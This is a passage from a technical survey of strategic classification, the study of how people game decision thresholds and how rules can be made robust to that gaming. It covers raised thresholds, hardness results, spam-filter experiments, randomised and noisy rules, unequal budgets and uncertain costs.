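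Shen and colleagues assume that a straight line perfectly separates the qualified from the unqualified, but raising the threshold also helps without that assumption. As with a single score, the raised threshold reproduces the old one's decisions on unmanipulated features, including its mistakes. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) note in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* that the best linear classifier for people who respond by changing their features is the best ordinary one with a raised threshold. So if everyone can change their features by up to the same known distance, manipulation doesn't lower the accuracy that the best linear classifier can reach.

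Equally accurate classifiers can differ in how many people have to manipulate. Shen and colleagues give an example with four qualified agents at (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), two unqualified agents at (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and a budget of 0.5. One correct classifier uses only the second feature and accepts values of 0 or more. Raising its threshold to 0.5 affects nobody, because every qualified agent has a value of 1 and the unqualified agents are 1.5 away. Another correct classifier gives the features weights of 1 and 2. When its boundary is also moved by 0.5, the qualified agent at (−1, 1) falls about 0.05 short and has to manipulate to be accepted. The first classifier is better because it leaves the widest possible margin between the two groups, and Shen and colleagues design their algorithms to find it.

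Adjusting a good line is simple, but finding one can be hard. Even without manipulation, finding the line with the fewest errors is NP-hard when no line is perfect. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If some line is perfect after agents respond to it, Sundaram and colleagues show how to find it quickly, provided that all agents face the same distance cost and no qualified agent values acceptance more than an unqualified one does. Equal budgets satisfy this condition. If the value of acceptance varies freely between agents, their method becomes NP-hard too, though they leave open whether another method might be fast.

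### Costs without this structure

For general costs, even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues consider metric costs, where a move costs the same in both directions and a detour never lowers the total cost. They prove that for a population of $n$ people, computing the strategic optimum to within $1/n^{\eta}$ is NP-hard for any constant $\eta > 0$. With $\eta = 1/2$ and a million people, this margin is a tenth of a percentage point. The result holds even if the school knows every applicant's features and label, so more data would not help.

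The problem is hard because accepting a state lets in everyone who can reach it. In the proof, each qualified applicant can reach several states, but so can unqualified applicants. The school gains only if it finds a set of states that together let in all the qualified applicants, with each state letting in the same few unqualified ones. Hardt and colleagues choose the costs so that finding such a set is equivalent to satisfying many logical conditions at once, a standard NP-hard problem.

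Settling for a rule that no small change improves, instead of the best rule, can also be hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) consider rules whose accuracy does not rise when the decision-maker switches the decision on any single state, and prove that finding one is PLS-hard. This puts it among the hardest problems of finding a solution that no small change improves, for which researchers expect no fast general method. Improving a rule one state at a time can therefore take impractically long, even with metric costs and known labels.

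These are worst-case results, and they don't rule out a fast method that always gets within, say, five percentage points of the optimum. In an intermediate case, agents can choose the lowest of $k$ separable costs, as when an applicant can either hire a tutor or retake a test. Hardt and colleagues use one threshold for each cost and require agents to pass all of them. Their algorithm tries every combination of candidate thresholds, which for 1,000 records is about a million combinations with two costs and a billion with three. Any cost function on a finite population can be written as the minimum of separable ones, but the number needed can be as large as the square of the population size.

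### Spam on Apontador

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users recommend and review places. *Pollution, bad-mouthing, and local marketing* (Costa, Merschmann and colleagues, 2014) had studied the site's "tips", short comments that users post about a place, using a labelled collection that the site supplied. The data contain 7,076 tips, half of them spam. Hardt and colleagues kept the 15 of the 60 features that best distinguish spam, and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

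The costs represent a spammer's lost revenue more than the effort of editing. Deleting a link or phone number is easy, but the spam may not serve its purpose without it, so removing one costs 1 per standard deviation. Gaining followers also costs 1, while adding words, capital letters or further tips costs 0.1. Hardt and colleagues say these values are rather arbitrary.

They compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that looks for the line with the widest margin between two classes. If their cost function were exactly right, the SVM would do very badly, since spammers could cross its line by trading one feature for another at no cost. To make the comparison fairer, they made the cost function that their algorithm used wrong in two ways. The simulated agents faced

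$$c_{\text{true}}(x, x') = (1 - \lambda)\max\{0, \alpha \cdot (x' - x)\} + \lambda\|x' - x\|^2,$$

in which the second term puts a cost on every move. The algorithm knew nothing of this term, and it also received a distorted version of the weights $\alpha$, with random noise added. In one set of runs the distorted weights pointed about 23 degrees away from the true ones. The researchers also varied how far agents were willing to move.

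In the paper's plots, the robust classifier beats the SVM even when agents manipulate only a little and the cost assumptions are quite wrong. This supports using the method for spam filters whose designers know the costs only roughly. But the responses were simulated, and the model assumes that people who write honest tips respond as readily as spammers do, which is the condition under which raising a threshold works best.

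Basing the weights entirely on costs also throws away what the SVM has learned about which features indicate spam. Hardt and colleagues therefore built hybrid classifiers, for which they mixed the SVM's weights $\beta$ into the assumed cost weights $\alpha'$:

$$\alpha'' = (1 - \gamma)\,\alpha' + \gamma\,\beta.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the robust classifier. With $\gamma = 1$ the algorithm keeps the SVM's weights and changes only the threshold, much as in the adjustment for distance costs. In tests of these two values and three in between, hybrids were more accurate over a wide range of settings. A company could keep its working spam filter and apply the same idea by treating the filter's output as one more feature that is somewhat costly to change.

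### Training with curved boundaries

In 2021 Levanon and Rosenfeld, in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, observed that few people used algorithms for strategic classification. They blamed the theory's strong assumptions, such as known and fixed costs, and methods that fit only narrow settings. They proposed simulating people's responses during training. Most modern training adjusts a classifier's weights in small steps, using calculations of how a slight change in the weights would change the errors. Best responses make this difficult because they change abruptly when the boundary moves out of an agent's reach, and the agent stays put instead of moving to it. Levanon and Rosenfeld replaced this abrupt change with a smooth approximation. Their method still needs a score that is linear in whatever people can change.

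Neural networks usually have curved decision boundaries, which make even an agent's best response to a fixed classifier hard to compute. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) starts from a weakness in an earlier approximation, in which simulated agents weigh cost against the network's raw score instead of its decision. Some of these agents move further past the boundary than they need to, and others stay put when they would gain by crossing it.

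In the new method, each simulated agent looks for the move that gains acceptance with the least effort, as long as that effort is less than acceptance is worth. The method searches in small steps and raises a penalty whenever a proposed move breaks either condition. If the final move still breaks one, the agent keeps its original features. The method therefore never counts a manipulation that a rational agent would not make, so finding more manipulations means coming closer to the true best response. For networks trained in the usual way, the new method found more manipulations than the earlier one on eight of nine datasets. On the Give Me Some Credit data, it found that 20.9% of borrowers could change the decision they received, compared with 5.0% under the earlier method. A network that holds up against the older simulated agents may therefore be much easier to manipulate than it looks.

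Training also has to account for how people respond when the rule changes. Geary and colleagues compute how a change in the network's weights affects decisions directly, with people's current features held fixed, and indirectly, through people's new responses. They compare this method with a simpler one that recomputes the responses at every step but ignores the indirect effect.

They trained small networks on nine public datasets, most of them about customers, borrowers or employees. For each dataset they set the cost so that about half of the people could get past an ordinary linear classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions after simulated responses.

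| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training without the indirect effect | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Credit card default | 81.6 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Employee | 74.9 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR analytics | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile c36 | 62.2 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
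| Water quality | 60.1 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The full method beat ordinary training on seven datasets, tied on one and lost slightly on one, with an average gain of 1.9 percentage points. The gain was clearly larger than the margins of error only on the churn, Give Me Some Credit, Houses and mobile data. On the mobile data, the simpler method beat the full method by more than 21 points, although Geary and colleagues write that the full method is consistently better. The full method evidently settled on a mediocre solution there, as step-by-step training of this kind can.

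The full method worked in a test on artificial data with two features. Qualified points fill a disc, and unqualified points form a half-ring around one side of it, with a narrow gap between them. Ordinary training drew a boundary that the unqualified points could easily cross. The full method moved the boundary away from them and towards the qualified points, which could still reach it, as a school does when it raises a threshold by the budget. With a curved boundary, though, people move in different directions, and Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that people's responses make some ways of dividing them impossible for any classifier.

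## When no fixed threshold restores accuracy

Raising a threshold by the budget $B$ recovers the accuracy lost to manipulation only if the scale continues far enough above the true cut-off, each step up uses some of the budget, and everybody has the same budget. With several features, the boundary between qualified and unqualified people must also be straight. If one of these conditions fails, even the best fixed rule may make many errors. A randomised classifier, which accepts some feature values with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, can sometimes make fewer errors.

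### A score with a ceiling

Braverman and Garg give an example with only two scores, 1 and 2. Half the people start with each score, and only those who start with a 2 are qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5, half of what acceptance is worth. If the decision-maker accepts only people with a 2, everyone with a 1 moves up, so the rule accepts everybody and is wrong about half of them. Raising the threshold above 2 rejects everybody, which is wrong about the other half. Every fixed rule is therefore right 50% of the time.

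Suppose instead that the decision-maker accepts everyone with a 2 and gives each person with a 1 a 50% chance. Moving up would raise that chance by 0.5 and cost 0.5, so nobody moves. The decisions are right for everyone with a 2 and for half the people with a 1, so accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If people moved whenever they broke even, as Milli and colleagues assume, the decision-maker would have to accept slightly more than half the people with a 1 to stop them from moving, and accuracy would be just under 75%.

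Any score with a maximum has this problem if the true cut-off is less than $B$ below the top. Suppose that in the 1-to-100 example only the people at 99 and 100 are qualified. With a budget of two steps, the right threshold would be 101, which is above the maximum score. The best available threshold is 100, but the person at 98 can still reach it, so it makes one error. Accepting people at 98 with probability 1/3, at 99 with probability 2/3 and at 100 always makes two-thirds of an error on average. Each step up costs one third and raises the chance of acceptance by one third, so nobody gains by moving.

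### Free moves

In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, people are split equally among the scores 1, 2 and 3, and those with a 2 or a 3 are qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 or moving down costs nothing, but moving up to 3 costs 0.9 from either lower score.

Under any threshold, or any other rule where a higher score never lowers the chance of acceptance, someone with a 1 can do at least as well as someone with a 2, because moving from 1 to 2 is free. If $p$ is the chance that the person with a 2 gets in, the expected number of correct decisions on these two people is at most $p + (1 - p) = 1$. Even if the decision on the person with a 3 is always correct, accuracy is at most 2/3, or 67%.

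Braverman and Garg's rule always accepts a 3, never accepts a 2, and accepts a 1 with probability 0.1. People with a 2 move to 3, at a cost of 0.9, because they are then certain to be accepted. People with a 1 stay at 1 because moving to 3 would raise their chance of acceptance by 0.9, which only equals the cost. The decisions are right with probability 0.9, 1 and 1 for people who start with a 1, 2 and 3, an average of 97%.

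This result is fragile because it depends on how people choose between moves. Braverman and Garg assume that people consider every move that gains more than it costs, and pick the one with the highest chance of acceptance. Under the usual best response, people maximize gain minus cost, so someone with a 2 does equally well with a move that costs 0.9 and guarantees acceptance or a move down to 1 that costs nothing and gives a 10% chance. If everyone with a 2 moved down, accuracy would be (0.9 + 0.1 + 1)/3, which is 67% again. People with a 1 and people with a 2 have the same options at the same costs, so only the way they break ties can separate them.

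### Groups with different budgets

Budgets often differ between people. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) gives the example of the SAT, where wealthier families can more easily pay for preparation courses and repeated attempts. The paper models two groups, one of which can manipulate more easily than the other.

Suppose a low-cost group and a high-cost group each have one person at every score from 1 to 100, and everyone with a score of 50 or more is qualified. The low-cost group has a budget of 4 steps and the high-cost group a budget of 2. The right threshold would be 54 for the low-cost group alone and 52 for the high-cost group alone.

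| Published threshold | Errors in the low-cost group | Errors in the high-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | accepts 48 and 49 | none |
| 53 | accepts 49 | rejects 50 |
| 54 | none | rejects 50 and 51 |

At a threshold of $t$, people in the low-cost group get in with an original score of at least $t - 4$, and people in the high-cost group with at least $t - 2$. Two people with the same original score between those points are equally qualified but get different decisions, so one decision is wrong. The error is accepting the low-cost person if the score is below 50, and rejecting the high-cost person otherwise. Thresholds below 52 or above 54 add further errors.

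Hu and colleagues prove that the best threshold always lies between the two groups' own thresholds, however the decision-maker weighs the two kinds of error. Everyone wrongly accepted is therefore in the low-cost group, and everyone wrongly rejected is in the high-cost group. They extend the result to several features with linear costs.

If scores are spread evenly, the groups are the same size, both kinds of error count equally and each point is as hard to gain as the last, every threshold in the range produces the same number of errors, as in the table. If the other conditions hold but each point is harder to gain than the last, the top of the range is best, because the two groups' reaches differ less at high scores. If each point is easier to gain than the last, the bottom is best.

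Group size also affects accuracy. Braverman and Garg consider two groups with the same normal distribution of scores and the same qualifications but different costs. If the costs are not too far apart, the threshold with the best overall accuracy is less accurate for the smaller group, whether that group's costs are higher or lower. Separate thresholds would remove these errors, but the law may forbid them, or the institution may not know who belongs to which group.

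### Curved boundaries

Responses move a straight boundary back by a distance $B$ and leave it straight. With a curved boundary, each person moves towards the nearest accepted point. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that when moving is equally difficult in every direction, everyone who starts within $B$ of an accepted point gets in, so the boundary changes shape as well as position.

Suppose there are two features and the budget is 2. A rule that accepts only the points in a disc of radius 3 admits the people who started within 5 of the disc's centre. A rule that rejects only the points in a disc of radius 5 keeps out just the people who started within 3 of its centre. If the rejected disc has radius 2 or less, the rule keeps out nobody, except perhaps someone who started exactly at the centre.

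Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld state the change in terms of curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary at a point. They count curvature as positive where the boundary bends around accepted points and as negative where it bends around rejected ones. If the published boundary has curvature $\kappa$, the boundary between the people who get in and those who don't has curvature

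$$\kappa' = \frac{\kappa}{1 + B\kappa}.$$

For the accepted disc of radius 3, $\kappa$ is 1/3 and $\kappa'$ is 1/5. However sharply the published boundary bends around accepted points, $\kappa'$ never exceeds $1/B$. Any part of the boundary that bends around rejected points with $\kappa < -1/B$ has no effect on who is accepted.

A decision-maker can offset people's movement by publishing a stricter rule if the qualified region is large enough. If people can move a distance of up to 2, publishing a disc of radius 3 lets in everyone in a disc of radius 5. But if the qualified people fill a disc of radius 1, no published rule will let in only them, because accepting even a single point lets in everyone within a distance of 2. If people are spread evenly, a disc of radius 2 around the same centre contains three unqualified people for every qualified one.

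Corners cause a similar problem. Suppose that students are qualified if they score at least 50 on each of two tests, and that they can move their pair of scores a straight-line distance of at most 2. Requiring 52 on each test works for most students, but a student with 50 on both would have to raise both scores by 2, a distance of 2.83, which is more than the limit. Lowering the requirement enough to let that student in also lets in some students with less than 50 on one test. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that no rule can let in exactly the people in a narrow strip, or in a region whose boundary curves too tightly around them, either.

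This undermines one of the main attractions of neural networks, that a large enough network can approximate any boundary. The network can still publish a rule with almost any boundary, but once people respond to the rule, many ways of dividing them are impossible. Neither a larger network nor better training of the kind Geary and colleagues developed helps.

Manipulation can reduce accuracy severely in constructed cases. If every qualified person on a line has an unqualified neighbour very close on each side, manipulation lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 67%, the same as rejecting everybody. If qualified and unqualified people alternate at whole-number scores, no rule classifies more than 70% of people correctly with a manipulation budget of 2, or 59% with a budget of 5.

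Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also ran two experiments with simulated data. In the first, they drew random curved boundaries, given by polynomials of degree 1 to 10, on a 200-by-200 square. For budgets from 2 to 40, they then found the lowest-degree polynomial that closely matched the boundary after responses. Small budgets hardly changed the degree. Larger ones usually raised it, because responses created sharp kinks where the boundary bent around rejected points. With the largest budgets and the most complicated boundaries, the degree fell well below its peak, because responses removed much of the original curve.

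The second experiment used 25 qualified and 25 unqualified points drawn from two normal distributions, and measured the highest accuracy any rule could reach on them after responses. Without responses, an unrestricted rule can always classify all 50 correctly. With responses, the maximum fell as the two groups overlapped more and as the budget rose, but it stayed well above the accuracy of the best straight line.

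The experiment measures how well a rule can fit 50 known people, not how well it would classify new ones. For two normal groups of the same size and spread, the most accurate rule for new people is a straight line, and raising its threshold restores all the accuracy lost to responses. Much of the accuracy lost in the experiment therefore came from memorising individual points, which would not have helped classify new people. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld suggest that responses may protect against this kind of overfitting. The loss would be real in a population where the qualified people truly form small or intricate clusters, but the experiment does not show how common such populations are.

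### Letting the chance of acceptance rise slowly

The randomised rule in the two-score example works because the chance of acceptance rises no faster than the cost of moving. Braverman and Garg show that this idea applies much more widely. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus qualified people's manipulation costs, averaged over the whole population. Their Theorem 1 states that at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to move. It assumes that a higher score never means a lower probability of being qualified, that moving down is free, and that a direct move never costs more than the same move made in stages.

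The proof starts from any rule $f$, where $f(y)$ is the chance of acceptance at score $y$. For each original score $x$, it takes the best net benefit that a person there could get, and uses that as a new chance of acceptance:

$$g(x) = \max_y \{ f(y) - c(x, y) \}.$$

Under $g$, nobody gains by moving from $x$ to $x'$. A person at $x$ could already have passed through $x'$ on the way to the best score, so $g(x')$ exceeds $g(x)$ by at most the cost of that move. The new rule is also at least as efficient as the old one. A qualified person who used to move for a better chance now has a lower chance, but loses no more than they save by not moving. An unqualified person's chance stays the same or falls, which can only improve accuracy.

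For the threshold of 52 in the original 1-to-100 example, this gives a chance of 1/3 at 50, 2/3 at 51 and 1 from 52 up. The rule makes one error on average and imposes no costs, whereas the threshold made no errors but cost the people at 50 and 51 a total of 1. Shifting the slope down by one point improves on both rules.

| Rule | Errors if nobody responds | Errors if everybody responds | Cost to qualified people if everybody responds |
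|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Threshold of 51 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Threshold of 52 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of 1/3 at 49, 2/3 at 50, 1 from 51 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

If everybody responds and only accuracy matters, the threshold of 52 is still best. The theorem holds only if the costs to qualified people count at least as much as errors. In this example, the randomised rule beats the threshold of 52 if those costs count more than two-thirds as much as errors.

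Another advantage of the randomised rule is that its errors don't depend on how many people would respond to a threshold, or which ones, because nobody has a reason to move. This matters for the conflict between strategic and non-strategic accuracy. The next table adds such a rule to the earlier figures for the single normal group, with $q = 50$ and $B = 5$. Moving one point costs 0.2, so the chance of acceptance can rise by 0.2 per point, from 0 at 47.5 to 1 at 52.5.

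| Rule | Nobody responds | Everybody responds | Only unqualified people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50 | 0% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Threshold of 52.5 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 19.7% |
| Threshold of 55 | 19.1% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Chance rising from 47.5 to 52.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A decision-maker who doesn't know who will respond could therefore halve the worst-case error of the midpoint threshold, and do better still if only unqualified people respond. These improvements depend on the cost being proportional to distance. If the cost grows with the square of the distance, very short moves cost almost nothing, so everyone on the slope gains by moving up a little. A quadratic cost also violates the theorem's condition about stages, because a two-point move costs four times as much as a one-point move, while two one-point moves cost only twice as much.

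Sundaram and colleagues prove that randomising does not improve accuracy for a single score if a move of a given size is equally hard from every starting point. This is consistent with the table, where a threshold of 55 already gives 0% error when everybody responds. They also show that randomising can help when there are two features, but never against an attacker who wants every decision to be wrong.

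### Drawing a classifier at random

With many features, a decision-maker can randomise between whole classifiers. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study a decision-maker who publishes a set of classifiers and draws one at random for each decision. People know the classifiers and their probabilities, but not which one will be drawn. The best mixture is at least as accurate as the best single classifier, because always using that classifier counts as a mixture.

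Suppose a college has a maths test and a language test. After applicants have prepared, it tosses a coin to decide which one counts. The examples of three applicants show how this discourages manipulation.

- One would fail both tests, and could cram for maths at a cost of 0.3 or for languages at a cost of 0.6. Either would be worthwhile if that test were certain to count. With the coin toss, cramming for maths buys a 50% chance for 0.3, but adding languages would buy another 50% for 0.6. The applicant crams only for maths and gets in half the time.
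- Another would also fail both, and each test would cost 0.7. A 50% chance is not worth 0.7, so this applicant does nothing.
- The last already passes maths and would need to spend 0.7 on languages. This applicant is content with a 50% chance and does not cram.

The coin toss affects qualified and unqualified applicants in these positions alike, so it improves accuracy only if enough of the people it discourages are unqualified. Geary and Gouk conclude that each classifier in a mixture should be accurate on unmanipulated data, and that getting past each one should require a different kind of manipulation.

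They tested this with decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on three public datasets with simulated responses. They compared mixtures of two trees with the best single tree at many levels of manipulation difficulty. At the level that most favoured the mixture, it was 13 percentage points more accurate on credit card fraud, 8 points on Give Me Some Credit and 15 points on house data. There was no gain when manipulation was too hard for anyone or easy enough for everyone, and on Give Me Some Credit the mixture did worse at some levels. The single tree came from the same pool as the trees in the mixtures, so a tree designed to allow for responses might narrow the gap. Mixtures of more than two trees added little.

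Randomising differs from keeping a fixed rule secret because reports of past draws from a mixture don't help people predict the next draw. Geary and Gouk simulated people who did not know which fixed tree was in use but could pool reports of its decisions. At first the secret tree did at least as well as the mixture. On the fraud data, about 100 reports were enough for people to work out the tree, and its accuracy then fell below the mixture's.

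### A promise worth breaking

A randomised rule works only if people believe the decision-maker will stick to it. In the two-score example, nobody moves, so the decision-maker sees everyone's true score. It could then reject everyone with a 1 and raise its accuracy from 75% to 100%. But if people expected this, those with a 1 would move up, and accuracy would fall back to 50%.

Braverman and Garg's Theorem 2 shows more generally that if a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the decision-maker can always do better by switching to another rule once people have responded. The decision-maker has no reason to switch only if the people who report each score with a random decision are as likely to be qualified as not. Otherwise, accepting or rejecting all of them would be more accurate. But then the chance of acceptance at those scores does not affect accuracy, so some fixed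 rule is at least as accurate.

The threshold of 52 in the 1-to-100 example needs no such promise. Once everyone has responded, everyone at 52 or above is qualified and everyone below is not, so the decision-maker has nothing to gain by changing the threshold. Randomised rules need an outside guarantee, for which Geary and Gouk suggest audits or random draws that the public can verify.

The promise to randomise is harder to keep when several institutions make decisions. Each college has little influence on how applicants behave, so it has little reason to follow a randomised rule for the benefit of all. Applying to more than one college also raises an applicant's chance of getting in somewhere. An unqualified applicant with a 50% chance at each of two colleges gets into at least one 75% of the time if the draws are independent, so the colleges would have to coordinate their odds.

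### Noisy scores

Braverman and Garg propose adding randomness to the score instead of to the decision. In the two-score example, suppose the decision-maker sees only a noisy version of the score. People with a true 2 always show a 2, but people with a true 1 show a 2 half the time. The decision-maker accepts everyone who shows a 2. Someone with a true 1 already has a 50% chance of acceptance, and making it certain would cost 0.5, so they don't change their score. Accuracy is 75%, as with the randomised rule.

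The decision-maker does not need to promise to accept people who show a 2 and reject those who show a 1. That is already its best choice, since two-thirds of the people who show a 2 are qualified and nobody who shows a 1 is. However, the decision-maker must be unable to see the true scores, which Braverman and Garg suggest policy could achieve by restricting the information that institutions may use.

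Adding normally distributed noise to a continuous score makes the chance of acceptance rise smoothly with the score. If cost is proportional to distance, nobody has a reason to move once the standard deviation of the noise is at least $B/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4 times the budget $B$. In the normal example with a budget of 5, that is 2 points. With this much noise, a threshold of 50 on the noisy score has an error of 6.3%, regardless of who would have responded to an exact threshold. This is slightly worse than the randomised rule's 5.0% but much better than the midpoint threshold's 9.9%.

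Noise can also make a threshold equally accurate for groups with unequal budgets, because enough noise to stop the group with the larger budget from manipulating also stops the other group. Overall accuracy can rise too. Braverman and Garg give an example with two equally large groups, one with ten times the budget of the other. When nobody manipulates, a threshold has an advantage over rejecting everybody. Their formulas imply that, with manipulation possible, the best threshold on exact scores keeps 88% of that advantage, while a threshold on noisy scores keeps 91%. When budgets differ less, the noise can reduce accuracy more than preventing manipulation improves it.

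The main objection to all these remedies is that they leave decisions to chance. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with identical features, and that some jurisdictions require college admissions to be deterministic. A noisy score formally meets this requirement, because two applicants with the same recorded score get the same decision. It still treats people with the same underlying score differently, as an exam can when one candidate has slept badly. In reply to the fairness objection, Geary and Gouk argue that a strict fixed rule also rejects some qualified people, often those least able to manipulate.

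Noise also has to be outside people's control. An applicant who can take a noisy test several times and submit only the best result improves their chance of passing with each attempt. If retaking the test is easy, it becomes a new form of manipulation.

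## When the size or form of the response is unknown

Raising a threshold by the budget works only if the decision-maker knows the budget. Suppose all scores lie within one point of the true cut-off of 50, half of them on each side, and people can raise their scores by up to 5 points. The right threshold is 55. A decision-maker who thinks the budget is 4 publishes 54 and accepts everyone, because even a person with a score of 49 can reach it. One who thinks the budget is 6 publishes 56 and rejects nearly everyone. In both cases, only about half of the decisions are correct.

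More generally, if the decision-maker assumes a budget of $B'$ and the true budget is $B$, the classifier accepts people whose original score is at least $q + B' - B$. It misclassifies those whose original scores fall between that point and $q$. In the earlier normal example, with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, a one-point mistake in the budget misclassifies only 4.0% of people. The harm therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off.

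### A slightly wrong cost

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that the problem in the first example is not limited to a single score. They consider linear classifiers and costs that grow with distance, where some features may be harder to change than others. For any two such costs that differ even slightly in how hard the features are to change, there is a population for which each cost allows a perfect classifier, but every classifier that is perfect under one cost is no better than a coin toss under the other. Without further assumptions about the population, a decision-maker who relies on a single estimate of the cost cannot guarantee any useful accuracy.

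That population is deliberately unfavourable, so they also study a more ordinary one. Half the people are qualified and half are not, and each group has a normal distribution with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. Let $m$ be half the distance between the groups' centres, and $e$ the distance by which a wrong cost estimate misplaces the boundary. The mistake then adds

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{\sigma}\right) - \tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m+e}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m-e}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

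to the error, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $m$ is three times $\sigma$, the right boundary makes almost no errors, but a boundary misplaced by $m$ makes 25%.

Small mistakes about the cost of changing a feature can cause large misplacements when that cost is low. If a point costs 0.2, the budget is 5, and overestimating the cost by 1% changes the budget by only 0.05. If a point costs 0.01, the budget is 100, and the same 1% mistake changes it by about one point. In a numerical illustration, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add more and more features, each with a lower cost than the last, and the extra error climbs towards 50% even when every cost is accurate to one part in ten billion. Few real populations have so many features with costs near zero, but the example shows why the percentage error in the cost is a poor guide to the error in the decisions.

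Overestimating the budget to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because it shuts out qualified people, as the threshold of 56 does.

### Planning for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose choosing a set of plausible costs and publishing the rule whose worst result over that set is best. Suppose a decision-maker in the normal example knows only that the budget is between 4 and 6. A threshold of 55 misclassifies at most 4.0% of people, whereas 54 or 56 could misclassify 7.9%. In the population within one point of 50, however, every threshold could misclassify half the people. Planning for the worst case cannot help when the range of possible budgets is as wide as the population's range.

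With many features, the search is easier than it looks because a cost function matters only through one number, the most that an agent can add to the weighted sum. The algorithm finds the value of this number that is worst for the current classifier, adjusts the weights slightly to do better against it, and repeats. It uses a version of the hinge loss, a standard substitute for counting errors that penalises both wrong decisions and narrowly correct ones. It also penalises how much agents can raise their weighted sum, which keeps the search from settling on a mediocre solution.

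After $T$ steps, the worst-case loss on the training data exceeds the lowest possible by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the steps halves the bound on the gap. Another result limits how much worse the classifier can do on new people. But the guarantee is for hinge loss, which can be much higher than the error rate, and it does not cover a true cost outside the chosen set. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld did not test the method on data. They intended it for cases where a decision-maker has only one attempt, as in some financial regulation. A decision-maker who can revise the rule can instead learn the budget from people's responses.

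The rule may also change the costs of responding to it. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a college that knows this year's costs but not next year's. The weights the college chooses this year determine the range in which next year's costs will fall. It minimises this year's loss plus the worst loss it could face next year, when it can choose a new rule after seeing the new costs.

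They simulated applicants with SAT scores and extracurricular activities drawn from published American statistics. The table gives the average number of errors and manipulations per 100 applicants for this method and for one that treats each year separately.

| | Each year separately | Allowing for the effect on costs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, first year | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Errors, second year | 23.7 | 7.4 |
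| Applicants manipulating, second year | 18.3 | 2.5 |

The college makes about one fewer correct decision in the first year and 16 more in the second, mostly because its first rule makes manipulation more expensive later. But Alhanouti and colleagues drew the second-year costs from the same range that the method assumed, so the simulation doesn't test a college that misjudges its influence. Their settings also allow a feature to become cheaper to manipulate when the college gives it more weight. Test preparation prices suggest the opposite, since they fell when colleges gave tests less weight.

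### People who miss the threshold

A decision-maker who knows the costs exactly can still be wrong about how people behave. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, object to the assumption that everyone within reach of the threshold moves exactly to it. If they did, scores would pile up there and leave a gap just below. American credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern at 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, although differences between lenders could have blurred it.

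The assumption also hides a problem for institutions that update their rules. Suppose a decision-maker learns each year who was qualified and adopts the threshold that would have been most accurate on that year's reported scores. If everyone responds to a threshold of 55 in the normal example, the decision-maker has no reason to change it, just as with the threshold of 52 in the 1-to-100 example.

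Now suppose that 10% of people never respond. Some qualified people remain between 50 and 55, so the best threshold on the data is 50. Once the threshold is lowered, unqualified people move up to 50, and the best threshold on the new data is just above them. People move up again, and the threshold rises a little each year. At about 52.4, so many of the people who have moved to the threshold are qualified that raising it again would do more harm than good. But keeping it there would reject the qualified people below it who never respond, so the best threshold on the latest data is 50 again, and the cycle restarts.

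Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no threshold is stable when some randomly chosen people, even one in a hundred, do not respond and the rest respond perfectly. They also compare perfect responses with many other kinds of behaviour in which nobody spends more effort or money than acceptance is worth, and a lower threshold never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Under mild conditions, the best threshold for perfect responses is at least as high as the best threshold for any of these. Wrongly assuming perfect responses therefore tends to put the threshold too high, which makes qualified people spend more effort or money than necessary.

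Their alternative is the noisy-response model. Each person responds perfectly, but to a threshold that differs from the real one by a random, normally distributed amount. This noise represents poor information, limited control over one's score or anything else that makes people imprecise. Some people stop short of the threshold, others go too far, and a few give up when they could have succeeded. Scores no longer pile up at one point, and a stable threshold exists even when some people never respond. In simulations, the best threshold placed a smaller burden on qualified people as the noise increased. An institution could estimate the amount of noise from experiments with individuals before it publishes a rule.

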